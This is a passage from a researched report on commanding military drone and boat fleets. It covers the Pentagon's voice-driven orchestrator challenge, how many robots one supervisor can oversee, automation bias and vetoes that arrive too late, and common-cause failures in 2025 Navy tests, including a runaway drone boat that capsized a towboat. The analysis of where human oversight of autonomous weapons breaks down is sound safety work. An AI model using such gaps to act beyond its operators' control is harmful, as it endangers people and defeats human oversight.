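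In demonstrations, companies have given models a wider role than translating orders. Scout AI (2026), a Californian firm, announced in February that its Fury model had turned a commander's objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. The company says the demonstration used real hardware, with no scripted control and nobody operating the vehicles by hand. But the evidence is a film that the company made and released, and a film of a successful run can't show how often the system misunderstands an order.

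An overall success rate would not be enough either, because it mixes errors that a solver can remove with errors that it can't. If a model fills in each field correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four main fields of the survey order (the goal, the sites, the deadline and the forbidden road) right about 92% of the time. With twelve fields, the figure falls to about 78%.

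If the same model also plans, and 95% of its plans are valid, the four-field order succeeds about 88% of the time. An exact solver would raise that only to 92%, because it can't correct errors in the model's translation of the order. A read-back that caught three-quarters of the remaining errors would raise it to about 98%. These percentages are invented, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since one misheard phrase can spoil several fields. Even so, a buyer should ask for translation and planning errors to be reported separately.

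A formal checker has the same limitation (see the earlier discussion of formal mission languages), but it can reject a bad plan before the robots leave.

In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars by treating a request in ordinary language as a constraint-solving problem. They argue that programming each scene by hand gives precise control but takes too much labour, while statistical models can draw on large amounts of data but struggle to give precise control in situations unlike those they learned from. Military missions involve many such situations, so the argument probably applies to them too. Mistakes matter less in simulation than in a military mission, though, because an engineer can discard a bad simulation and run another.

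### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge could produce better evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy launched it on 13 January 2026 and gave companies until 25 January to apply. The organisers are offering up to $100 million in total and expect to make several awards (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Companies could enter only before the first round of testing, or "sprint". The sprints become harder, and a company that fails to complete one is eliminated. Companies that perform well are to move straight into follow-on contracts.

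The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with vehicles from different makers. NextGen Defense adds that the companies must supply only software, that existing vehicles should need little modification, and that the fleet must stay within limits the operator sets. An unsigned article in AI Spectrum India also lists a universal command format, a choice of actions from "platform playbooks" and robust logs. These would closely match steps 8 and 9, but the article is weak evidence of what the government requires.

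The guidance to companies has stricter requirements about radio links. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes a requirement that the orchestrator work with intermittent connections, and a warning that it may eventually have to run without cloud access. The orchestrator must also show operators realistically the state of communications and what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". The "sent, not confirmed" label from the previous section would be one way to do this.

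Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group at the launch, said that the human must always keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. Voice control makes this harder. Its advantages, according to Breaking Defense, are that people speak faster than they type, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes off a screen. But a soldier who isn't looking at a screen can't see that R2's route follows the north road. A spoken read-back has to be short, so it should give the limits first and then the assignments.

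The competition also covers more than moving vehicles. It has five phases, starting with software alone and adding live vehicles later, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The Pentagon's description of the later stages includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". An error in translating an order would mean repeating a test in the first phase, but the same error in the last phase could direct a weapon.

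### What the AI companies offered to do

Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, which carries the report, also cites an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the company had not submitted its own bid and that two partners had chosen to include its open-source model in theirs.

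Bloomberg saw a document for one of those bids, dated 25 January. The contractor Applied Intuition led the bid and was to provide the interface. Sierra Nevada Corporation was to handle integration, and Noda AI was to supply the orchestration software that controls the drones. A graphic in the document placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines and described its job as command and control for "Mission Control". That sounds broader than translation, but both descriptions could be accurate if the model only passes orders on to Noda's software. Even then, spoken orders would pass through the model before reaching the fleet, so it would matter just as much if the model dropped a limit from an order.

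Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported on 16 February that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered the contest, again citing unnamed sources, and NDTV lists their proposal among the successful ones. They reportedly took on more of the work, collaborating across the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. That broader role doesn't establish that xAI's language model would plan missions or choose targets, because conventional software could handle those tasks.

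Later reports contradict Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), which called xAI the only bidder among the leading AI laboratories. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Anthropic had proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, with human oversight and without autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. This role was potentially wider than OpenAI's because coordination could include assigning tasks. The Pentagon did not select the proposal, for reasons Bloomberg couldn't identify.

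Google's proposal was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records that refer to an internal ethics review before the decision. Google's official reason, according to the same records, was a lack of "resourcing".

Several defence officials told Bloomberg anonymously that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control the drones' behaviour. Several also worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. The second concern is more useful for a reviewer, because a bid can limit the AI to translation on paper while its "translator" still determines what counts as a threat. Requiring human approval after a read-back would address this concern, as long as the read-back includes such choices.

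### Ten months later

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator programme. Senior Chief Max Strasiser of Project Agincourt said that the software placed the operator "at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Bloomberg had described a six-month competition, but the challenge was still unfinished after ten months. The department will publish results when it is complete, and none appear to have come out yet.

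ExecutiveGov reports that the evaluation included live testing and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different unmanned systems. Both matter to a force short of operators. But an orchestrator can reduce workload by asking the operator fewer questions, and in the survey mission that could mean not asking whether R1 may cross the north road. The results will be much easier to judge if they also include how many orders the software misunderstood and how many of those errors the operators caught before the vehicles moved.

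## Setting how many robots one person supervises

An orchestrator lets one person give orders to many robots, so someone has to decide how many. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. A planning officer can estimate it from two durations measured on a single robot. The estimate covers only the work of keeping the robots busy, so the limit may be lower if the supervisor must also judge particular actions before the robots take them.

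### Calculating fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) observes that a more autonomous robot leaves its supervisor free time for other robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below a set minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to give the robot new instructions.

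Suppose a survey robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it works, its supervisor can attend to 20 other robots for 30 seconds each before returning to the first. Therefore:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, write the same formula as the sum of the two times divided by interaction time. With 21 robots, the supervisor is busy for the entire ten and a half minutes it takes to attend to them all. A radio call from headquarters would delay the whole cycle, so 21 is a maximum and a poor choice for a normal shift.

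Interaction time is hard to measure because much of the supervisor's effort is mental. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and the time a robot stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those.

Mary Cummings and colleagues extended the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. If each interaction also involves 30 seconds of waiting, fan-out falls to 600 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 11. Adding waiting time is correct when the wait occupies the supervisor, for example in working out what the robot has been doing or listening to a read-back of the order. If a robot queues while the supervisor deals with another one, only the robot loses time. The limit then depends on how much idle time the mission can tolerate.

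Averages also don't show when requests arrive together. Under the survey's MinSum plan, R1 and R2 both reach their sites at minute 5, so one has to wait if both need attention on arrival. Under MinMax, the robots arrive at minutes 5, 7 and 9, and none has to wait. The two plans have the same fan-out but suit different supervisors.

The formula also works best for similar robots on separate tasks. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator must keep switching between them to hold the box straight. For tasks like this, the operator's work can grow faster than the number of robots. They report that earlier research found one operator could command eight to twelve robots at once, depending on the circumstances. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal limit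 impractical because the number varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Two teams tried much larger numbers in DARPA's OFFSET programme, which developed swarms of small air and ground robots for use in towns. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for people, explosives and intelligence, and some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth.

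*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The study examined two commanders, who usually took turns, from the team led by Raytheon BBN. Both had helped develop the system and spent three to eight hours a week using its virtual-reality interface. An ordinary soldier with less experience of the system might therefore manage fewer robots.

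The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November one commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different machines. That total counts every machine used at some point, so fewer may have been moving at once. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at the same time, but all were simulated, and simulated vehicles never got stuck behind one another. The largest real fleet, 140 vehicles on the last afternoon, had two commanders.

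*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the CCAST team's whole fleet at the final exercise was 183 real vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* puts the number deployed at once at up to 250, but that was the team's goal.

### Measuring the commanders' workload

Adams and colleagues collected workload data on twelve shifts. Rain forced the team to run four of them in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles only. The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload score, and the team counted a score of 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload,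 stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

The headset had no eye tracker, so the software used a fixed value for visual workload, although one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. They had also trained the software on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress seems to have raised the physical scores of commanders who were barely moving, so some of the measured overload may not have been real.

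Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) showed overload, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because Adams and colleagues divided by the normal scores alone. They also write that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, which is consistent with such a small share of the time if each spell of overload was short. Spells of 30 seconds, for example, would have occurred about 63 times, or once every 16 minutes.

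The overload came in clusters. Four of the twelve shifts had none, and two shifts by the same commander accounted for more than half of it. On 16 November, invited visitors watched for the first 35 minutes, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16% of that time, so an average of 3% would be a poor basis for staffing a period like that.

The longest spell, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had been failing since the shift began at noon. No real vehicles were on a mission, and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated ones. The commander was trying to issue orders that the system did not carry out. A fan-out calculated for normal operation would not have predicted this, because the work came from the breakdown rather than the number of robots.

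The paper describes the missions as successful but doesn't count how many the commanders completed or failed. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams calls the result a first step and stresses that the overload was never sustained. That is a fair reading of the workload scores, but they measure effort, so they can't show how many mistakes the commanders overlooked.

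### The other team

The second OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator control 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator drew areas and routes on a map, and software turned the drawings into tasks for groups of robots. In one mission, the operator deployed every available vehicle with nine such commands.

The operator worked with a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who watched the network and the robots' condition, and a field officer who handled logistics and safety. Eight or nine others supported them, and a specialist from the radio supplier helped with the network. Counting everyone, there were about 13 robots per person. Some of these people were needed only because the robots' batteries ran down quickly and the test had safety rules. But the team had set its roles by finding out how much one person could handle without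 overload, and it gave the decisions and the controls to different people.

The missions were also less demanding than the number of robots suggests. The ground vehicles couldn't navigate precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the first phase, deployment and reconnaissance. Taranta and colleagues expect that better robots would have needed a wider range of commands, especially for coordinated assaults. When hardware failed or the automation wasn't good enough, the operator couldn't create new tasks for the swarm and left robots idle. Robots may also sit idle when a supervisor has too many of them, so a fleet's software should record how long each robot waits for instructions.

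### Eighteen seconds for each decision

Both teams showed that one person can direct a large fleet, because a single command can set many robots to work. Judging what each robot does is a separate job. A commander can send 100 robots to inspect a town with a few commands, but if each robot must ask permission before entering a hospital's grounds, someone has to review each request.

If 100 robots each make two requests an hour, their supervisor receives 200 requests and has 18 seconds for each. Working at that pace leaves no time to follow the mission, answer the radio or think about the next order. If those tasks took half of each hour, the supervisor would have nine seconds per request.

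Requests also arrive at irregular intervals. If they come at random and the supervisor takes exactly 15 seconds over each, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 38 seconds before the supervisor starts on a request. A more careful supervisor who spends 17 seconds on each picture can hold up the whole fleet, because the average wait rises to almost two and a half minutes. At 18 seconds or more, the queue keeps growing.

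Real robots might produce far more than two requests an hour. In one OFFSET run, 100 robots operated by Taranta's team detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Software could read the tags and interpret them. If a person had needed to confirm every detection, that would have taken up the whole shift.

The calculation matters most where rules (covered in a later section) call for human judgement over the use of force. Planners who assign 100 armed robots to one person and promise that this person will judge every strike should state how many requests they expect and how long each decision takes.

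### Automation bias, lost awareness and late vetoes

People under this kind of pressure may start to accept whatever the software proposes, or assume that nothing is wrong because it has raised no alarm. Researchers call this automation bias. It could develop because the software is usually right. If it is right 99 times out of 100, a supervisor with 200 requests an hour will see about two bad ones. Someone who approves everything after a two-second glance will need less than seven minutes an hour and be right 99% of the time, so the approval log will look excellent even though both bad requests were approved.

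An approval rate therefore doesn't measure whether a supervisor is paying attention. A better test, run during an exercise, is to insert requests that should be refused and count how many the supervisor refuses. Neither OFFSET paper reports such a test, so it isn't clear from the exercise how strongly automation bias affected its commanders.

It does show how much work it takes to avoid relying on the allocation software. A supervisor who checks every allocation can end up with no time to command the fleet. On one shift with both real and simulated drones, the team told a commander to launch only the simulated ones, because a real launch might have endangered the safety crew. The software would pick either kind, so the commander had to choose each drone by hand. The commander later described feeling "red lined" in such situations, although the workload software recorded little overload. One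 of the two commanders also said that whenever they couldn't rely on automatic allocation, they had no attention left for higher-level tasks.

A supervisor also needs situational awareness, which means knowing where the robots are and what they are about to do. During one communications failure, the commander kept issuing orders even though the positions on the screen were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. In half a minute, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres, about the width of the mock town.

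Such delays can make a veto useless. If a survey robot waits 20 seconds for an objection before it descends, but its announcement takes 30 seconds to reach the screen, the robot starts down ten seconds before the supervisor can read the message. The same happens without any radio delay if the announcement spends 38 seconds in a queue. The supervisor can still press "stop", and the log will record a veto by a person even though the robot had already started its descent.

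Something similar happened on 17 November. The commander launched a mission at 13:31 in strong wind, and drones of one older type began falling almost immediately. The interface wasn't receiving the drones' positions, and the commander couldn't start ordering the remaining ones of that type home until 13:37. The workload score at 13:40 averaged 55, which counts as normal, so a normal score doesn't show that the supervisor can stop the fleet.

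### Preset plays, alert filters and a second supervisor

Supporters of large fleets reply that good design can remove most of this work. They propose preset plays, filters that hide unimportant alerts, and shared supervision. The OFFSET exercise offers some evidence on all three.

The strongest evidence is for plays, which are stored group tasks, such as "survey this building", that the supervisor adjusts and sends to many robots at once. Adams says in the Oregon State interview that workload rose while commanders prepared a play and dropped significantly once they had sent it. Launching a complete mission plan hardly changed workload. Automatic routines help in a similar way. If a drone's battery lasts 20 minutes, 100 drones need 300 battery changes an hour, or one every 12 seconds. In the Raytheon team's system, a drone with a low battery could request a replacement, though people still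 changed the batteries.

In the fan-out formula, a play spreads one interaction over several robots. If a 30-second command sets ten robots to work, each needs three seconds of attention, and fan-out rises from 21 to 201. But this raises only the number of robots a person can direct. If ten robots then need permission to enter ten different sites, the supervisor still has ten decisions to make.

Plays can also be hard to change. One OFFSET commander said the interface had no real way to amend a mission plan in response to new intelligence, and that a single wrong signal at the start could have very bad consequences. The commanders handled surprises by creating new tasks themselves, which took more effort, so plays save the most work when the mission goes as expected.

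Filtering also reduces the number of decisions. The Raytheon team's interface showed only the most relevant tags unless the commander asked for all of them. If a filter passes on 20 of the 200 hourly requests, the supervisor has three minutes for each. However, the filter then determines which actions need a person. If 1% of the 180 hidden requests were important, the supervisor would miss almost two an hour without knowing they existed. The tags also made filtering unusually easy, because a computer can recognise a printed tag far more reliably than it can recognise a person or a weapon. Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors in a real system might increase the workload. A fleet's owner should regularly have someone review a random sample of the hidden requests.

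Sharing the work gives each supervisor more time, but the OFFSET evidence for this is thin. On the last afternoon, the two commanders divided the team's part of the town between them. One had no overload and said the arrangement lowered the workload. But that commander had also had no overload the previous afternoon while supervising 31 vehicles alone, and network failures kept many robots idle during the shared shift. The other commander, whose workload nobody measured, found the shared shift harder. There was more talk in the room, and it wasn't always clear which commander had caused something near the boundary between their areas.

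Having a second supervisor can also lead to sudden handovers. If two people supervise 12 robots each and one person loses contact, the other may suddenly have 24. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, reported the colour of the one that disappeared, and rated the workload. Changes of only two drones had little effect on accuracy. After a small increase, people tended to find a given number of drones no harder, or slightly easier, to monitor, but after a small decrease the workload tended to stay high. With changes of eight or more, the effect on workload faded, but increases lowered accuracy.

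Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than commanding a fleet, and software could do it. Still, the results support adding robots a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of lingering workload. That might be reasonable when the number of robots falls, but an abrupt increase seems a bad idea because it made people less accurate and some reported stress or panic.

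A planning officer should set the number by calculating one limit for directing the robots and another for judging their actions, then using the lower one. Suppose each decision takes 30 seconds, each robot needs two an hour, and the supervisor keeps half of each hour free for other work. That leaves time for 60 decisions, or 30 robots, even if plays would let one person direct 200. A fleet of 100 would need four supervisors. The officer should then repeat the calculation for the busiest ten minutes of the mission, when several robots reach their sites together or the network fails, and either add supervisors for that period or have the robots wait safely until a supervisor is free.

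## Preventing one fault from disabling or misdirecting the whole fleet

A supervisor can look after 30 robots if they run into trouble at different times. But in a common-cause failure, one fault makes many robots fail at once. The fault may be in software that every robot runs, a setting copied to all of them, or a radio link they share. Spare robots help when a motor breaks, but they don't help if they share the fault with the rest of the fleet.

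### Why a mass failure is rarely a coincidence

Suppose a fleet has 30 boats, and each has a 2% chance of failing on any one mission. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.6 boats fail per mission, and on more than half of all missions none does. The chance that exactly k boats fail is

P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k boats out of 30. Adding up the results for every k from 12 to 30 gives the chance that 12 or more boats fail together, which is about 2.5 in 10 trillion. A fleet that sailed every day would have this happen about once in 11 billion years.

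Now suppose the boats also share a software fault that has a 1% chance of stopping all of them on a given mission. The chance of a mass failure is then at least 1%, about 40 billion times higher than without the fault. Better engines or sensors would not bring it below 1%.

This danger may not be apparent from the failure rate of a single boat. If the shared fault accounts for half of each boat's 2% failure rate, the fleet still loses an average of 0.6 boats per mission, but on about one mission in a hundred it loses all 30. Engineers call the shared fraction of the failure rate the beta factor, which here is 0.5, and a buyer should ask for it along with the overall rate. The beta factor matters for small fleets too. With independent failures, the survey mission would lose all three robots eight times in a million, but with a beta factor of 0.5 it would lose them at least once in a hundred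 missions.

### Three US Navy tests in 2025

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled, as Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The idle boats soon became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel worked until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. The boats relied on Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril that can direct many machines at once.

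It is very unlikely that so many boats failed independently. Even if each had a 20% chance of failing, 12 or more out of 30 would fail only about 1% of the time. Four sailors blamed the software configuration, which the boats probably shared. In a follow-up report, they wrote that unless someone immediately corrected and vetted it, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

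Anduril replied in a blog post that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The company also said that the stories lacked context and clearly came from competitors. DroneXL (2025) reported that the post acknowledged failures in Lattice itself and called such failures an unavoidable part of development. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that this is what happens to companies that disrupt an industry. Failures are to be expected in testing, and competitors may well have talked to reporters. But the number of failed tests is weak evidence about common-cause failure, because a test counts as one failure whether one boat stalls or a dozen do.

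The second incident involved a single drone boat. On 23 June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a harbour in California with their autonomy software switched off. *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a history of the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence, describes how one drone boat, which ran software from the contractor L3Harris, lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, which required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water.

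The drone boat then turned back and moved quickly toward him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out. This took about three minutes, and the captain of the first towboat had no way to take control of the drone.

A Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Manson, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the boat's safety lock. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control machines from different makers. Neither point explains why one mistaken message could disable the lock. Engineers later added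 a physical button to the boats to block such commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently.

In July 2025 a boat made by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies struck the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and The Maritime Executive wrote that the BlackSea boat seemed to continue on its course afterwards. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment to Reuters.

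An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and the separate autonomy software. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two other people. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the safety of its product. The unit gave no public reason for the pause, so the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

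Only the May failure was fleet-wide. In June one boat received a wrong command, although later changes to other boats suggest they had the same weakness. In July one boat stalled and another failed to avoid it. Replacing a faulty boat would fix a single-vehicle fault, but it would not have helped in May if the replacement had the same configuration.

### When every boat uses the same link

A shared fault can also lie outside the robots. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Starlink's close to 10,000 satellites make it hard for an enemy to disable the network by destroying some of them, but they did not protect the boats when the whole service failed. Different software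 on each boat would not have restored their connection either.

Some shared faults appear only when many machines operate together, so a test with one machine can miss them. During Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble handling the amount of data needed to control several boats and flying drones. In its safety report, which Reuters reviewed, the Navy blamed limitations "under multiple-vehicle load", along with problems in radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

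Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the military accepts such vulnerabilities because Starlink is available almost everywhere. Starlink is also cheap. His argument is strongest when the boats can do something useful, or at least harmless, during an outage. A second radio that carried only short messages, such as "stop" or "return", would need far less capacity than a full replacement for Starlink and might prevent the worst outcomes. It would also cost money and add another part that can fail.

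### A safe state can cause an accident

A safe state is the condition a robot enters when something goes wrong. For a boat, this often means idling the engine, which works well at a dock or in empty water. But in May the idle boats were in the way of other vessels, and in July another boat failed to avoid a stationary one. The 80-metre rule in the June accident was presumably meant to prevent collisions, but it was dangerous while the boat was attached to something.

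Designers usually choose between stopping, returning and landing. The earlier section on lost-link rules compared some of these choices for one robot that had lost contact. If a shared fault sends the whole fleet into its safe state, the robots can also endanger one another:

| Safe state | Advantage | Danger for one robot | Added danger for a whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Needs no route home | A boat drifts, a ground vehicle blocks a road, or a hovering drone runs out of battery | Stopped robots block each other and the crews sent to collect them |
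| Return | People get the robot back | The robot may not know its position, or the way home may no longer be safe | Robots converge on one place and have to queue |
| Land | A drone comes down before its battery is empty | It may land on people, water or a busy road | Crews must find and collect robots over a wide area |

Suppose 30 drones return together to a single landing pad, and each landing takes 30 seconds. Landing them all would take 15 minutes. If each drone arrives with ten minutes of battery left, only 20 will reach the pad, and the other ten will have to land elsewhere. A test with one drone would not reveal this problem. Assigning ten drones to each of three pads would bring them all down within five minutes.

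The safe state also shouldn't depend on the part that has failed. A drone that has lost its satellite position can't reliably fly home, but it may still be able to hover and use a camera to find a clear place to land. If only its camera has failed, it would do better to fly home. The safe state depends on the robot's location too. In the survey mission, R2 could land if a fault appeared over a field, but over the north road it should first move clear of the traffic.

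Each extra safe state makes a robot's behaviour harder to predict and adds software to test. A reasonable compromise is to store a short list of safe states in order of preference, with a simple condition for each. For example, a drone might return if it knows its position and has enough battery, and otherwise land at the nearest clear place. Before launch, someone should work out where every robot would end up if they all entered their safe states at the busiest moment of the mission.

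### Getting a stop command to every robot

A commander can broadcast a stop command to the whole fleet. If each of 30 robots has a 90% chance of receiving it, an average of three will miss it, and the chance that all 30 receive it is only about 4%. Sending the command three times raises the chance that every robot receives it at least once to 97% if the losses are independent, though radio losses often aren't.

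Robots that receive the stop command can forward it to others, as they would a cancelled task. Each robot should acknowledge the command only once it has entered its safe state. The commander's screen should show how many robots have stopped, how many have received the command but are still moving, and how many have not answered. If the command takes 40 seconds to arrive, a boat travelling at 15 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time.

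The expiring permissions discussed earlier work even for a robot that no message can reach, because they need no stop command. But they also mean that a failed transmitter at headquarters stops the whole fleet. If the permissions of 30 robots expire at the same moment, all 30 will head for the same landing pad together. Staggering the expiry times would spread out the arrivals, but some robots would keep going longer than others.

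A stop command must work even when the main software fails. If a robot's software is rejecting all inputs, as it did on the boats in May, it may also reject the order to stop. The usual remedy is a separate receiver that runs its own small program and connects directly to the motor or flight controls. The June accident shows that people nearby also need a switch, because a captain alongside a runaway boat can't wait for someone on the dock to find the stop command in a menu.

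The separate emergency-stop circuit adds weight and can itself fail. If a false signal can trigger it, the circuit becomes another source of common-cause failure. The next section covers protecting it against forged messages. Accidentally stopping the whole fleet is easier to prevent if the commander can stop a single robot or group and must take one extra step to stop them all. That step should be quick, because the commander will have little time to work through menus if every robot has a fault.

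### The same mistake in every robot

A shared fault may leave the robots working but make them all commit the same mistake, which is often worse than stopping them because nothing seems to be broken. Scharre argues that people's errors vary more than those of autonomous systems, and that identical robots will probably keep repeating an error until someone intervenes. He warns that a large number of autonomous weapons could attack the wrong targets before their operators understood what was happening.

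Suppose the survey robots all run the same program, which mistakes pictures of smoke for pictures of buildings. If all three sites are smoky, the fleet will report three successful inspections, but the commander will have no useful pictures. Sending a second robot to each site as a check would produce six wrong reports, which might make the commander more confident.

A fault shared by every robot may not affect them all at once, because its trigger may reach them at different times. Under the MinSum plan, R1 and R2 arrive at their sites at minute 5 and R3 arrives at minute 10. A person who sees smoke in R2's picture at minute 7 therefore has three minutes to give R3 different instructions. A bad update or a date-handling error can affect the whole fleet at the same moment, leaving no time to intervene. For each component the robots share, a reviewer should ask whether a fault in it could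 be triggered in every robot at once.

Soldiers can share mistakes too, as when a platoon whose members all carry the same wrong map walks into a minefield. Training the next platoon better takes months, while engineers can correct identical robots with one update. These objections weaken the contrast with human soldiers, but a fault could still spread through a fleet faster than anyone can correct it.

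### Two automated fleets facing each other

Scharre's second argument is that two opposing autonomous forces, even if both work as intended, could react to each other so quickly that a crisis escalates before people on either side can respond. Neither side will show the other its software, so neither can test the two systems together.

For example, suppose two neighbouring countries patrol a strait with unarmed boats, and each has programmed its fleet to keep two more boats there than the other side has. The first country has ten boats in the strait, so the second sends twelve. The first then raises its number to fourteen, and so on. If each response takes 30 seconds, there will be 20 responses in ten minutes, and the country that moved last will have 50 boats in the strait. A commander who was in a meeting for those ten minutes would miss the whole build-up, even though both programs had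 followed their rules exactly.

A limit on one side is enough to stop this build-up. If the first country had allowed itself no more than 15 boats, it would have ended with 15 boats against 17. But its commander would have to accept being outnumbered by two, and in a real confrontation many commanders would want an exception to the limit.

Scharre compares the danger to the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices sharply down before they largely recovered, within about half an hour. The trading programs resembled two opposing fleets in that competing firms had built them in secret and they reacted to each other faster than people could follow.

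In other ways the comparison understates the military danger. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. No authority can pause both sides of a military confrontation, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed. Rivals could agree in advance on a way to halt their fleets, but each would need to trust the other to use it.

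The comparison also exaggerates the speed of a fleet. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, while a boat at 30 knots needs almost 11 minutes to cover ten kilometres. Boats also run out of fuel, and governments can require a human to decide whether to send more. Missiles leave much less time to intervene, and so would robots that were already close to each other when the crisis began. No publicly documented conflict has yet escalated through a chain reaction between two autonomous fleets, so the argument rests on reasoning and on cases from other fields. That is enough to justify testing a fleet against opponents that behave unexpectedly, but not to estimate the probability of such an escalation.

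### Limiting how many robots a fault can reach

Sending an update to all 30 boats at once puts them all at risk. In a staged update, three boats might get the new version first, then ten, then the rest, with a day of operation between stages. If the new version disables boats at startup, the fleet loses three instead of 30. The engineers must be able to restore the old version, preferably without using the software they just changed.

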